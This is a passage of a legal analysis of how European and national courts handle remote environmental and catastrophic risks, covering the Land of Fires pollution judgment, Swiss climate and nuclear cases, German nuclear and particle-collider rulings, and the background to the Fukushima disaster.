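An invented example shows why such proof is almost impossible. Suppose that in a normal year 200 out of every 100,000 people die of cancer, and that pollution raises this to 220. Among 2.9 million people, the pollution would cause 580 additional deaths a year. But the chance that it caused any one of the cancer deaths would be only 20 in 220, or about 9%, so no family could show that it had probably killed their relative.

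The judges refused to require the applicants to link a particular substance to a particular illness. Sommardal's *A Landmark Judgment* explains that they found the risk to life serious, genuine and ascertainable. According to paragraph 390, the risk was also imminent, because the applicants had lived for a long time in municipalities that the state had identified as polluted, and the pollution there had been "ongoing, omnipresent and unavoidable for decades".

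The legal scholar Stefano Zirulia, in Verfassungsblog's *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (2025), describes this as a change of viewpoint. The Court looked forward from the evidence officials had at the time and asked when they should have recognised a danger to life, whereas the Italian government looked back from each illness to find its cause. Population studies can show that everyone in an exposed group faces a higher risk, even though they cannot explain one person's cancer. Only a few years earlier, in *Cordella and Others v Italy* (2019), the Court had applied Article 8 to a steel plant despite studies showing higher mortality nearby.

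The European Court of Human Rights also nearly merged the two tests in *Cannavacciuolo*. It decided whether Article 2 applied together with the merits, and relied on one finding about the risk to hold both that the article applied and that the state had a duty to act. This caused no problem in Campania, where the authorities had known about the danger for years. It could cause one in the case of the undetected leak, because a court that combined the tests might conclude that Article 2 did not apply to people drinking poisoned water.

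### Doubt about the effects

Nobody knew exactly what the waste had done to each applicant. In paragraph 391 the Court held that this uncertainty did not remove the state's duty to protect them, because officials had long known of the general risk. Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR’s Role in Environmental Matters*, reports the Court's reasoning that a state could otherwise deny that a problem existed and so deprive Article 2 of its effect. Italy had left much of the pollution unmapped and delayed health research, so it would have benefited from its own inaction if the uncertainty had excused it.

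In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court used the precautionary principle, but its reasoning covers only doubt about how much harm the waste had caused, and to whom. Scientists already knew that dioxins and heavy metals are dangerous, and health officials had recorded more cancers. In *L.C.B.*, by contrast, it was doubtful whether the radiation could cause the child's illness at all, and *Cannavacciuolo* does not overturn that result. A regulator with only a theory that a product might be harmful could still distinguish its position from Italy's.

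Uncertainty did affect what the state had to do. Paragraph 395 lists five duties, and the Court considered the first of them primary:

- assess the pollution comprehensively, including which areas it affected and how badly;
- manage any risk that the assessment revealed;
- investigate the effects on residents' health;
- combat the dumping, burying and burning of waste;
- give residents timely information about the risks.

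This order makes sense when the evidence is incomplete. In 1996 officials knew enough to start testing the soil, though not enough to clean up the whole area. Since an assessment costs much less than closing an industry, judges can reasonably demand it on weaker evidence. Heri notes that the first inquiries had reported rising cancer rates in the 1990s, yet Italy passed no legislation until 2013 and began carrying out the health measures only in mid-2016. The Court found this response far too slow and fragmented, and held unanimously that Italy had breached Article 2.

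### Two years to produce a plan

When the Court finds that a state has breached the Convention, it usually leaves the remedy to the state's government. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* it declined to prescribe measures because climate policy was too complex. In *Cannavacciuolo* it issued a pilot judgment, which it uses when a systemic problem affects many people besides the applicants. Sommardal reports that the Court had never before issued one in an environmental case.

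According to the European Court of Human Rights' short official notice, *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025), the Court gave Italy two years from the date the judgment became final to draw up a comprehensive strategy for the area, set up an independent body to monitor progress, and create a public information platform. The strategy must include deadlines and the necessary resources. It must also cover decontamination and the identification of polluted areas beyond the farmland that Italy had concentrated on until then.

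These orders mostly concern planning and disclosure, and let Italy decide how to clean up each site. Sommardal considers them less intrusive than those of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the United Nations Human Rights Committee in comparable cases. The two years run into 2027, so it is too early to say whether the orders will work.

### A licensed foundry and more climate cases

The pollution in the Land of Fires came from crime, and the judges said they had considered this when they applied Article 2. A government could therefore argue that the judgment does not extend to activities it has licensed. Zirulia, writing on Verfassungsblog, thinks the criminal origin of the pollution should make no difference as long as people's lives are in serious and immediate danger. His view seems right, and the argument for protection may be stronger for licensed activities, because a state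 has more control over a factory that needs its permission than over criminals who dump waste.

Three months later, the European Court of Human Rights had an opportunity to settle the point in *L.F. and Others v. Italy* (2025), which concerned a foundry that had operated in Salerno, also in Campania, since 1960. Radina (2025) recounts in *Is Article 8 Enough?* that a 2006 urban plan described the foundry as "absolutely incompatible" with its surroundings, yet the authorities let developers build homes there without relocating the foundry. The 153 applicants lived within six kilometres. Researchers later found raised levels of mercury, cadmium, arsenic and dioxins in local people's blood. Officials punished the company several times and sometimes suspended production, but they always let it restart.

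The residents won under Article 8. They could not prove that the foundry had made them ill, but the Court accepted that its pollution had made them more vulnerable to illness and had significantly affected their quality of life. It also criticised the Italian authorities for focusing on present and future emissions and disregarding the cumulative harm from past ones. A regulator that checks only whether this year's emissions are lawful may miss a dose that has built up over sixty years.

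But the Court declined to examine the complaint under Article 2, saying that Article 8 is generally sufficient when the pollution has a single source and affects a limited area. Judge Georgios Serghides, who had also sat in *Cannavacciuolo*, dissented on this point because studies had linked the exposure to higher mortality. His objection is persuasive, since a known source a few kilometres away is closer to its victims than waste scattered across ninety municipalities. The risk in Salerno was, if anything, easier to call imminent. The majority never considered whether the danger was too remote, so *L.F.* does not establish that it was.

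The choice of article probably made a modest difference for the residents. Zirulia points out that Article 8 lets a state weigh people's well-being against economic interests, whereas Article 2 leaves it discretion only over how to protect life. Even so, the Court told Italy it could remedy the breach by making the foundry compatible with a residential area or by relocating it. It rejected the applicants' request for a pilot judgment.

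Individuals who complained about climate change did worse. In 2025 the Court declared *De Conto v Italy* and *Uricchio v Italy* inadmissible. Pavli reports on Verfassungsblog that the judges found no individual standing in either case, nor in other climate cases against Germany, Austria and Norway, for reasons similar to those in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. He suggests that future applicants should also show that they have no workable way to adapt to the heat or other effects.

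By June 2026, when Pavli was writing, the Court had not decided a second case on whether a country's overall climate policy was adequate. In its recent *Fliegenschnee* decision, it had held that the Convention gives nobody a right to a particular measure, such as a ban on selling fossil fuels. This is consistent with *KlimaSeniorinnen*, under which people can demand an adequate plan but states have wide discretion over methods.

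### What the successful applicants could show

In all three successful cases, the harmful exposure had already begun. The residents of Campania had lived among the waste for years, people near the Salerno foundry had toxic metals in their blood, and Switzerland had just been through several of its hottest summers on record. The applicants also had measurements or statistics that showed harm across a group, even if nobody could trace one person's illness to its cause.

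Governments had produced or accepted much of this evidence. Italy's parliament had repeatedly investigated the dumping, Salerno's planners had described the foundry as incompatible with its surroundings, and Switzerland had calculated that its target was too low. In each case, the state could not plausibly claim that it had been unaware of the danger.

The people at risk could also be identified. An official list named the ninety polluted municipalities, and the Salerno applicants all lived within a fixed distance of the foundry. The Swiss association spoke for its members, although it sought a policy that would benefit everyone. The group can evidently be very large, since the Court found an imminent risk in *Cannavacciuolo*, where it numbered 2.9 million people. But the Court still turned away applicants who had not shown that they lived in one of the listed municipalities.

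In earlier cases under Article 8, people complained before exposure had begun. The villagers in *Taşkın* won because officials had disobeyed the Turkish courts, while the complaint in *Hardy and Maile* failed because the United Kingdom had good rules and had studied the terminals. Applicants can bring a case over a future danger, but to win they have probably needed to show that officials failed to study it or ignored the law.

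### Whether the Court relaxed imminence

*Cannavacciuolo* can be read as keeping the requirement of imminence. Poisonous smoke that people are breathing today is close to them in space and time, even if it takes twenty years to kill them. On this reading, the judges only clarified that the threat, rather than the death, has to be near. British courts reason similarly when they call a risk immediate if it is present and continuing.

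*Brincat* is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing changed. The sick Maltese workers could not rely on Article 2 despite years of exposure, partly because their conditions would not inevitably lead to the fatal cancer. Under the reasoning in *Cannavacciuolo*, long exposure to a known danger might have been enough. The workers were still at risk after their exposure ended, because asbestos can cause cancer long after a worker last breathes it. This weakens any distinction based on the Italian pollution being ongoing. Sommardal accepts that death may now be rather remote for each individual.

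The Court therefore seems to have redescribed what must be imminent and relaxed what an applicant must prove. It is uncertain how far this will go. A chamber of seven judges decided *Cannavacciuolo*, and it cannot overrule the Grand Chamber, which had cited *Brincat* with approval only nine months earlier. On the other hand, Eicke was one of the seven, and he joined the unanimous finding under Article 2 despite his objections in the Swiss case. He may have done so because he saw an important difference between toxic waste in the applicants' own municipalities and emissions that mix in the atmosphere.

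The new approach does not require each person's risk to be high. In the invented example, pollution raised a resident's chance of dying of cancer by only 1 in 5,000 a year. Suppose a chemical store has the same annual chance of exploding and killing everyone nearby. Its neighbours face the same additional risk, but they have breathed nothing harmful, and statisticians will find no additional deaths among them until it explodes. The neighbours could argue that storing explosive chemicals is inherently dangerous, and engineers might calculate the risk precisely. But they would have to persuade the judges that a 1 in 5,000 chance is serious and imminent without the evidence of existing harm that helped the residents of Campania.

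## Who can complain before the harm happens, and what must be proved

A state can breach a duty that nobody can enforce until someone gets hurt. Even if the neighbours of a chemical store are right that its regulator knows the safety rules are too weak, the European Court of Human Rights will examine their complaint only if the weak rules affect them personally, and it may want evidence that a disaster is likely. They must also complain against the right state and show that better regulation could have made a difference. If they fail on any of these points, the regulator can carry on as before.

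### Complaints about a future violation

The European Convention on Human Rights lets people apply to the European Court of Human Rights only if they claim to be victims of a violation. This requirement of victim status rules out an *actio popularis*, a complaint that someone brings in the public interest without being affected. In paragraph 460 of *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the Court explained that it does not normally review a country's law in the abstract. Nobody may complain about a law just because they believe it violates the Convention.

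According to paragraph 470, the Court can in theory examine a violation only after it has happened, so people who expect a violation to affect them later can complain only in highly exceptional circumstances. The applicant then needs "reasonable and convincing evidence" that a violation affecting her personally is likely; suspicion or conjecture is not enough. In 1995 the European Commission of Human Rights, which screened complaints at the time, rejected one from residents of French Polynesia who objected to France's nuclear tests in the Pacific. The residents could not simply rely on the dangers inherent in nuclear testing, but had to argue in detail that inadequate precautions made harm to them sufficiently probable.

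In environmental cases, the Court also considers how severe the harm or risk is, how long it lasts and how close to it the applicant lives. *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation in the European Court of Human Rights* finds that the older judgments require the harm to be severe, comparatively intense, specific to the applicant and close in time. In *Fägerskiöld v Sweden*, for example, the Court found that noise and light reflections from wind turbines were not severe enough.

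However, if a regulator's rules are already inadequate, the violation arguably exists today, even if the accident never happens. Alison Hardy and Rodney Maile, for example, could complain about the gas terminals at Milford Haven without showing that a ship would probably explode there. Someone who fears an improbable disaster therefore has better prospects if she complains about what the regulator is failing to do now.

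### The neighbours of two Swiss reactors

Residents near two Swiss nuclear power stations complained to the European Court of Human Rights that no Swiss court would consider whether the reactors were unsafe. They did not ask it to decide that question itself. The applicants in *Case of Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997) lived four to five kilometres from the Mühleberg plant, whose operator applied in 1990 to extend its licence indefinitely and produce 10% more power. The residents submitted expert opinions and argued that the plant had serious construction defects that could not be repaired and made an accident more likely than usual. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, received more than 28,000 objections. It rejected them all in December 1992 and licensed the plant for another ten years, and Swiss law allowed no appeal to a court.

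The residents relied mainly on Article 6, which entitles people to a hearing before an independent tribunal when a decision determines their civil rights. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they were victims, because the Federal Council had treated their objections as admissible. It also accepted that Swiss law gave them a right to adequate protection from nuclear risks and that the dispute was genuine and serious. But they lost by twelve votes to eight. The majority found the connection between the licence and their rights "too tenuous and remote", because the residents had not shown that each of them faced a danger from the plant that was "not only serious but also specific and, above all, imminent" (paragraph 40).

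In a dissent joined by six colleagues, Judge Pettiti complained that the majority had not explained why the residents had to prove imminence at the outset. They had never had the chance to show a court how serious the danger was. He asked whether local people first had to be "irradiated before being entitled to exercise a remedy". He also quoted the residents' point that the authorities had given iodine tablets in advance only to people in the zone closest to the plant. The distribution of tablets is good evidence that the danger was specific to people in that zone, but not that it was imminent.

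A government may decide whether its country uses nuclear energy, but a court can still check whether a particular plant meets the legal conditions for its licence. Judge Foighel drew this distinction in his dissent from the European Court of Human Rights judgment on the Mühleberg plant. It answers some lawyers' objection that nuclear licensing was too political for a hearing of this kind. Stefan Trechsel, a member of the Commission, stressed in a dissent included in the Court's records that nuclear power was a matter of national importance and heated public debate. Yet the majority itself had described the Mühleberg decision as closer to a judicial act than to general policy.

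A company that wants a licence can get a hearing more easily than the neighbours of a dangerous plant. In *Benthem v Netherlands* (1985), a garage owner who wanted to supply liquefied petroleum gas was entitled to a tribunal because the licence affected his business, and he did not have to prove that anyone was in danger. After *Balmer-Schafroth*, neighbours may have to prove danger before a court will hear them.

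Twelve residents near another Swiss reactor, Beznau II, brought a similar complaint with more evidence to the European Court of Human Rights in *Case of Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000). They relied on reports by a German institute, which said the reactor's safety systems were very seriously flawed compared with those of more modern reactors. The institute also accused Switzerland of accepting risks that other countries would no longer tolerate. Swiss inspectors, however, had rated the plant's condition as good, and a probabilistic safety analysis had found an accident unlikely. A team from the International Atomic Energy Agency had been largely satisfied but recommended improvements.

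The residents lost by twelve votes to five. The Court again found no serious, specific and imminent danger, although it added that the residents' arguments only had to be "sufficiently tenable", according to InforMEA. Swissinfo reported that the judges regarded the use of nuclear power as a policy decision. The dissenters thought a national court should have assessed how great the danger was.

The German reports described a reactor that was less safe than newer ones. That may be a good reason to refuse a licence, but it can hardly prove that an accident is imminent. Under this test, neighbours would probably get a hearing only when a plant was close to failure, and by then a court might be too slow to help them.

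*KlimaSeniorinnen* relaxed the imminence test for climate change. The Court held that a case should not be shut out solely because the harm is not strictly imminent, provided the future harm is real and highly probable without state action. It found that the Swiss courts had breached Article 6 by failing to engage seriously with the association's case. This reasoning could help people who face a slow harm that scientists confidently expect, but it does much less for people living near a reactor, because the danger they face, though possibly grave, is never highly probable.

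### Individuals who complain about climate change

Climate change puts pressure on the idea of a victim because it affects everyone to some degree. In paragraph 484 of *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court worried that a generous definition would let people use the courts to change general policy. But with a narrow one, even obvious failures by a government might escape review. It settled on two conditions, which appear in paragraph 487:

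- the applicant must be highly exposed to the adverse effects of climate change, so that the harm or risk to her is significant;
- she must have a pressing need for individual protection, because measures to reduce the harm are absent or inadequate.

The threshold is "especially high" (paragraph 488). Judges must consider factors including how likely the effects are, how far in the future they lie, whether the risk is local or general, and how vulnerable the applicant is.

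None of the four women in the case met these conditions, although three had medical certificates describing how heat affected their health. One wore a pacemaker and had collapsed from the heat in her doctor's waiting room. Another had asthma and chronic lung disease, and her doctor thought it highly probable that heatwaves linked to climate change had made her condition worse. The Court was not satisfied that the women were unable to protect themselves with the measures available in Switzerland. On the same day it rejected *Carême v France*, a complaint by the former mayor of a coastal town at risk of flooding, because he no longer lived there.

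In *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*, Sefkow-Werner (2025) argues that the Court could have treated climate risks like other impending environmental hazards. She doubts that any individual will meet the test in practice. She also distinguishes a complaint about harm to a very large number of people from a complaint in the public interest. However large the group, each person in it may have suffered a violation of her own rights.

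Her distinction matters for catastrophic risks. If an accident would kill everyone in a country, no resident is more exposed than the others, so a court that looks for someone unusually exposed will find no one. People in a village threatened by a smaller accident would more easily qualify. The climate test does not formally apply to other dangers, but the judges could easily adopt a similar test for them because they fear admitting everybody.

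### Associations

The Swiss association's complaint succeeded, although its members' complaints had failed. The Court does not normally regard an association as a victim of pollution, because an association has no health that pollution could damage. An association can sometimes represent a victim who cannot act for himself. In *Câmpeanu v Romania* (2014), the Court let an organisation complain on behalf of a severely ill young man who had died in a psychiatric hospital and had no relatives.

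In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the European Court of Human Rights went further. It reasoned that climate cases need money and expertise that few individuals have, and that an association may be one of the only means of giving a voice to the people whom climate change will affect most in future. Under paragraph 502, an association can bring a climate case if it:

- is lawfully established in the country concerned or has standing to act there;
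- pursues a dedicated purpose, in accordance with its statutes, of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people there;
- is genuinely qualified and representative to act for people who face specific threats or harm from climate change.

The Court also considers whether the association is non-profit, what it does, who belongs to it and how it governs itself. The people it represents do not have to meet the strict test for individuals.

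Judge Eicke called this combination "the worst of both worlds". In his view, the Court could justify a special rule for associations only if no individual could ever qualify as a victim, but it had left open the possibility that one could. Sefkow-Werner replies that the Court had no reason to exclude all future individuals in a case about four women, and that earlier exceptions had also departed from precedent. But she acknowledges that, unlike in *Câmpeanu*, nobody had identified a particular victim. The association seems to have represented people whose rights climate change affects but who cannot complain on their own.

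Sefkow-Werner thinks the rule could most obviously be extended to other environmental litigation, since the Court had drawn on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty about public participation in environmental decisions. In *Cannavacciuolo*, however, the judges refused to extend it to associations complaining about toxic waste, holding that the rule rested on the special features of climate change. Judge Frédéric Krenc criticised the refusal because he thought the reasons for hearing associations also applied to serious pollution on such a scale.

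Krenc has the better argument. Tracing the effects of buried waste also takes expertise and money, and the people who will suffer from it may be children or not yet born. The refusal did little damage in that case because individual residents could complain and won. It would matter far more for a danger that had not yet exposed anyone, because an association might be the only possible claimant. An association concerned with a technology that poses another catastrophic risk would have to argue that the risk is more like climate change than like a waste dump.

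### A real prospect of changing the outcome

An applicant whose case reaches the merits must link the state's failure to her harm. National courts often ask whether the harm would have happened *but for* the failure. The European Court rejected that test in *E. and Others v United Kingdom* (2002). Four siblings complained about social workers in Scotland who had not properly monitored their mother's partner after he was convicted of indecently assaulting two of the siblings. The Court held that it was enough if the authorities had failed to take reasonably available measures that "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm".

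The Grand Chamber confirmed this in paragraph 149 of *O'Keeffe v Ireland* (2014). In 1973 a teacher sexually abused Louise O'Keeffe at a state-funded primary school under church management. A parent had complained about him two years earlier, but Ireland had no effective system for getting such complaints to the state. Although the teacher was the main cause of the harm and nobody could be sure that a better system would have stopped him, the Court held Ireland responsible because such a system might reasonably have been expected to avoid the risk or at least reduce it.

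Suppose a regulator skips an inspection that had a 30% chance of finding a fault, and the fault later destroys a plant. Under the *but for* test, the victims lose because the accident would probably have happened anyway. A 30% chance seems to meet the European Court of Human Rights' "real prospect" standard, though the Court has never set a minimum figure. That standard especially helps victims of a regulator's failure, since an inspector can seldom guarantee that a precaution will work.

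A court hearing a complaint before an accident can only ask whether a measure would reduce the risk, because there is no outcome yet that the measure could have changed. The Court accepted this in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, where it described the state's duties on climate change as essentially duties to reduce risks to individuals.

### Harm with many contributors

Causation is harder to prove when several states contribute to the same harm. Suppose ten countries let factories discharge a toxin into a shared sea, and the fish become inedible if at least six of them do so. If one country stopped, the other nine would still make the fish inedible, so each country can correctly claim that its own failure made no difference. Even the Strasbourg standard, read literally, would excuse them all. It would not excuse them if each discharge made the fish a little more poisonous, because one country could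 then mitigate the harm by stopping.

Switzerland produces roughly a thousandth of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, so it could make a similar argument, which lawyers call "drop in the ocean". The Court rejected it in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, holding that each state is responsible for its own share of the effort, whatever other states do. *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation in the European Court of Human Rights* calls this a creative reinterpretation of the "real prospect" standard, since Switzerland could not have materially improved the applicants' situation by cutting its own emissions.

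Stoyanova (2025), in *In Search for the Content of States’ Positive Obligations*, takes the reasoning apart. In paragraph 425 the Court separated four causal links:

- from emissions to climate change;
- from climate change to effects on human rights;
- from a state's acts or omissions to harm, or a risk of harm, to particular people;
- from one state's conduct to harm that many states have helped to cause.

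Stoyanova objects that these links hardly mattered in the end. When the judges assessed Swiss policy, they did not return to the "real prospect" standard they had set out earlier. Because they had found no individual victim, they had no specific harm to trace to Switzerland. In her view, causation gives a positive obligation its content by identifying the measures that would have protected someone. Without it, the Court could describe Switzerland's duties only in abstract terms.

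She is right about the gap in the reasoning, but a strict test would have let every state escape responsibility for a harm they all cause together. The Court's solution depends on having a way to divide up the effort. This is fairly easy for climate change, where effort can be measured in tonnes of carbon, but other shared dangers may have no such unit.

For some dangers with many possible sources, a regulator cannot plausibly say that its own precautions are pointless. Suppose that twenty countries each have one laboratory with a 1% chance of releasing a deadly virus, and that one release is enough to cause a pandemic. A country that makes its own laboratory safe removes about a twentieth of the total risk, even if the other nineteen do nothing.

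### Dangers licensed in another country

About 21,000 of the objections to the Mühleberg licence came from Germany and Austria. The Federal Council let people in the zone closest to the plant take part in the proceedings, but not objectors who lived further away. The European Court of Human Rights also limits complaints from abroad, because Article 1 of the Convention obliges each state to protect the rights of people "within their jurisdiction", which normally means people on its territory.

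In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), six young people living in Portugal complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of 33 states. They argued that by controlling the emissions, these states controlled the applicants' interests under the Convention. The Grand Chamber accepted that a state's emissions can affect people abroad, but held that this did not bring them within its jurisdiction. With narrow exceptions, a state has jurisdiction outside its borders only when it effectively controls foreign territory or its agents exercise authority over a person there. This left only the complaint against Portugal, which failed because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts.

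The judges feared that any other answer would make every member state responsible to people almost anywhere in the world. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights was less cautious in a 2017 advisory opinion. It said that people harmed across a border can fall within the jurisdiction of the state where the damage originated, if that state effectively controls the activities that caused it.

The Swiss reactor Beznau II stands five kilometres from Germany. A Swiss villager can complain that Switzerland regulates it badly, but a German villager just across the border usually cannot, even if the same accident would kill them both. The German villager might argue for an exception because the danger comes from one identifiable plant, unlike emissions that mix in the atmosphere. If that argument fails, she can complain only against Germany, which cannot inspect the reactor or withdraw its licence.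 Germany could warn her, prepare an evacuation and press Switzerland for information. If it did these things properly, it would have met its own duties, however weak the Swiss rules were.

### Suing before and after the event

Many of these difficulties disappear after an ordinary accident. The injured are plainly victims, and close relatives can complain on behalf of the dead. Applicants do not have to prove that an explosion was likely, but they still have to show that the state should have known of the danger. The state must also investigate, and if it alone holds the relevant records, the Court may expect it to explain what happened.

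Claimants who complain before the harm happens have intact evidence but must prove more with it, and time may work against them. The association in *KlimaSeniorinnen* first asked the Swiss authorities to act in November 2016 and obtained its judgment in April 2024. The oldest of the four women, born in 1931, had died by then. Emergency orders rarely protect claimants while they wait. In 1999, while Beznau II was shut for maintenance, its neighbours asked the European Court of Human Rights to keep it closed until the judgment. Sixteen judges refused and one abstained. In 2008 the Court also refused an emergency request from opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva.

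Making claimants wait until after an accident can be reasonable if they will still be able to sue. An accident that kills fifty people leaves relatives, records and a court. One that kills everyone in a town may leave only distant relatives and burn the inspection files, and one that destroys a whole country might leave no relatives, records or court. If a regulator expects to answer for its mistakes only after an accident, its legal reason to prevent one therefore weakens as the possible damage grows, and almost disappears when the whole country could be destroyed. A claim about a risk that large is useful only if somebody brings it in advance, when the Court is most likely to find that no one is yet a victim.

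## National courts on remote risks and regulators that failed to act

The residents near Mühleberg and Beznau never got a Swiss court to examine whether the reactors were safe. German law lets people who live near a nuclear plant challenge its licence, and German judges have used such cases to work out how unlikely a disaster must be before the state may license a plant. Courts in Japan, France, Britain and the United States have mostly considered such risks after the harm, when victims sue the state because its regulator did too little.

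### The fast breeder at Kalkar

In December 1972 the authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder at Kalkar, in North Rhine-Westphalia. A fast breeder is a reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the licence revoked. A local court rejected his claim, but the higher administrative court in Münster thought parliament should have set more concrete rules for a technology with such grave implications. According to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, an abstract of the Münster court's August 1977 decision, the court considered the Act unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed fast breeders. The court referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

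Section 7 of Germany's Atomic Energy Act lets the authorities license a reactor only if the applicant takes every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology, but it does not list the precautions. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the section and regarded its open wording as an advantage. The judges reasoned that a fixed safety standard would soon fall behind the science. Tying the standard to current knowledge makes it stricter as scientists learn more, which the judges called a dynamic protection of basic rights.

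The standard is demanding, as the legal scholar Winter (2013) explains in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany*. If scientists consider a precaution necessary but engineers cannot yet build it, the authority must refuse the licence. Officials must consider dissenting scientists as well as the mainstream, and the applicant must supply the information showing that the plant is safe. The Constitutional Court also held that the acceptable probability of an accident falls as its possible consequences become more serious, whereas the Osman test has no such sliding scale.

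The judges required only that current science and technology make serious damage practically impossible. They did not demand absolute safety, because no authority could then license any technology. Any uncertainty beyond this threshold of "practical reason" is residual risk, which everyone must bear as part of living in society. Rybski notes that the concept is controversial but that the Court has applied it consistently.

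According to Winter, experts took practical reason to mean that a core meltdown combined with a leak in the containment had to be less likely than about one in a million per reactor per year, although critics have called the standard too vague to guide anyone. At just below that limit, the 17 reactors Germany had in 2011 would together have about a 0.07% chance of such an accident over forty years. The limit of what counts as a residual risk has changed over time. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the authorities accepted that such an accident was more likely than they had assumed. In 2008 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that terrorist attacks on nuclear sites were not a residual risk and required precautions.

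The duty continues after the licence is granted. Under *Kalkar*, where reasonable doubts exist, every organ of the state must make every effort to recognise possible dangers in time, and the legislature may have to reconsider a policy when circumstances change. The regulator can order improvements to a running plant, and must withdraw the licence if the plant poses a significant danger that further orders would not remove. However, the state often has to compensate the operator for new safety measures unless the plant itself poses a significant danger, which Winter says is hard to prove. The state may therefore have to pay when a regulator acts early on weak evidence, which gives the regulator a reason to delay despite its duty of precaution.

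Few opponents of nuclear plants won in court. Judges annulled several licences for the Mülheim-Kärlich plant, partly because the authorities had disregarded the risk from earthquakes, but by then the plant was already running. Its operator threatened to claim compensation from the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and eventually gave up the plant in return for permission to generate the same amount of electricity at its other reactors. Every lawsuit against the licences for the Kalkar breeder reactor failed. Builders finished the reactor in 1985, but the state government had turned against nuclear power and the plant never got its operating licence (Marth, 1992, *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*). The project ended in March 1991.

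### A claimant who feared the end of the world

A challenge to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva tested the German standard against an alleged threat to the whole Earth. CERN, the research organisation that runs the collider, planned to collide protons at energies no laboratory had reached. Under some theories of gravity, such collisions could create microscopic black holes. A German woman living in Zurich feared that one of them might grow until it swallowed the Earth, perhaps within five years. She wanted the government of Germany, one of CERN's twenty member states, to press for a limit on the collider's energy until experiments had disproved the danger.

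Most physicists thought the fear of tiny black holes baseless, because any that formed should evaporate at once. Even if they did not, cosmic rays have always caused comparable collisions in the Earth's atmosphere, and dense stars could not exist if such black holes could destroy them. The lower courts refused the complainant an emergency order, and the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up her complaint in *2 BvR 2502/08* (2010).

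The judges did not make her wait for a final judgment. They accepted that none would come before the collider reached the energy she considered critical, and that if she was right, her loss of rights would then be permanent. They also confirmed the sliding scale from *Kalkar*, under which the greater the potential harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Current science must practically rule out that an experiment will cause an apocalyptic event. If scientists are discussing a comprehensible way in which a catastrophe might happen, or cannot entirely exclude one, the state must take precautions and, if it takes part in the dangerous activity itself, must stop doing so.

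The complainant lost because she had not substantiated the danger. Under paragraph 15, a complainant must first show that a danger exists, and then that the state did nothing about it or that its measures were obviously useless. Isolated warnings do not oblige the state to investigate further, let alone to refute them. Someone who doubts established physics must engage with the evidence against her view with sufficient expertise, and cannot rely on assumptions that contradict accepted knowledge in the field. Her additional theories, such as an "atto-quasar", had not appeared in any scientific publication, and nobody had worked them out even in outline.

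Under paragraph 26, the size of a possible disaster obliges the state to act once there is a substantiated warning, but the complainant must still substantiate that warning. The Court distinguished the nuclear cases, where everyone agreed that the reactor contained deadly radioactivity and disputed only whether engineers could control it. In the collider case, the existence of the danger was in dispute. The greater the possible disaster, the lower the probability a complainant has to show, but the complainant still needs a plausible mechanism. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a terrible enough danger.

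A US federal court rejected a similar lawsuit. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) reports that the judge found no "credible threat of harm" and noted that the US government did not control the Large Hadron Collider.

The German legal scholar Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk*, calls the Constitutional Court's standard ambivalent and thinks it makes risk assessment a question of political responsibility as well as knowledge. The American legal scholar Eric Johnson makes a sharper criticism in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on the litigation over the collider. He argues that judges who cannot assess the physics need not defer to the physicists. They can ask whether a safety assessment rests on unsettled theory, whether its calculations might contain mistakes, and whether the people who wrote it want the experiment to go ahead.

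Some arithmetic supports Johnson. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one such report in 10,000 is fundamentally mistaken, and the true chance in those cases is one in 1,000. The mistaken reports alone then contribute a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the published figure. The German complainant objected that her government had adopted the majority's assessment without checking it. The Court held this objection inadmissible, but it also held that the state must exhaust the available sources of knowledge and carry out an expert analysis of the risk. Johnson's questions would help a judge enforce that duty without choosing between physical theories. They probably would not have saved her case, because the argument from cosmic rays relies on what has already happened in nature, not on whether black holes evaporate.

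### The tsunami at Fukushima

Unlike the German cases, the Japanese cases concerned a disaster that had already happened, and the courts had to decide whether the state should pay for it. The first four reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant stood on ground ten metres above the sea. In July 2002 a government committee of earthquake experts published a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench, an undersea fault zone off the coast. The committee estimated a chance of about 20% that a large tsunami-causing earthquake would occur somewhere along the trench within thirty years. It concluded that such an earthquake could occur off Fukushima as well as further north, where one had struck in 1896.

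In September 2006 the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, told nuclear operators to reassess their plants against new guidelines that required protection even against extremely rare tsunamis. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), asked an affiliated company to calculate how large a tsunami the earthquake in the 2002 assessment would cause at Fukushima. The affiliate reported around April 2008 that the wave could reach 15.7 metres at the south-eastern edge of the site and leave about 2.6 metres of water beside the building that housed reactor 4. TEPCO began studying possible defences, but stopped without building any and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to research the assessment instead. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) attributes that July 2008 decision to an executive named Muto.

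The minister of economy, trade and industry could order an operator to alter or stop using a plant that did not meet technical standards. No minister gave TEPCO such an order on the basis of the 2002 assessment. On 11 March 2011 the largest earthquake ever recorded in Japan sent seawater over the site from the east and the south-east, to a depth of up to 5.5 metres near the main buildings. The water flooded the emergency power supply, so operators could no longer cool the reactors, and the fuel in three of them overheated.

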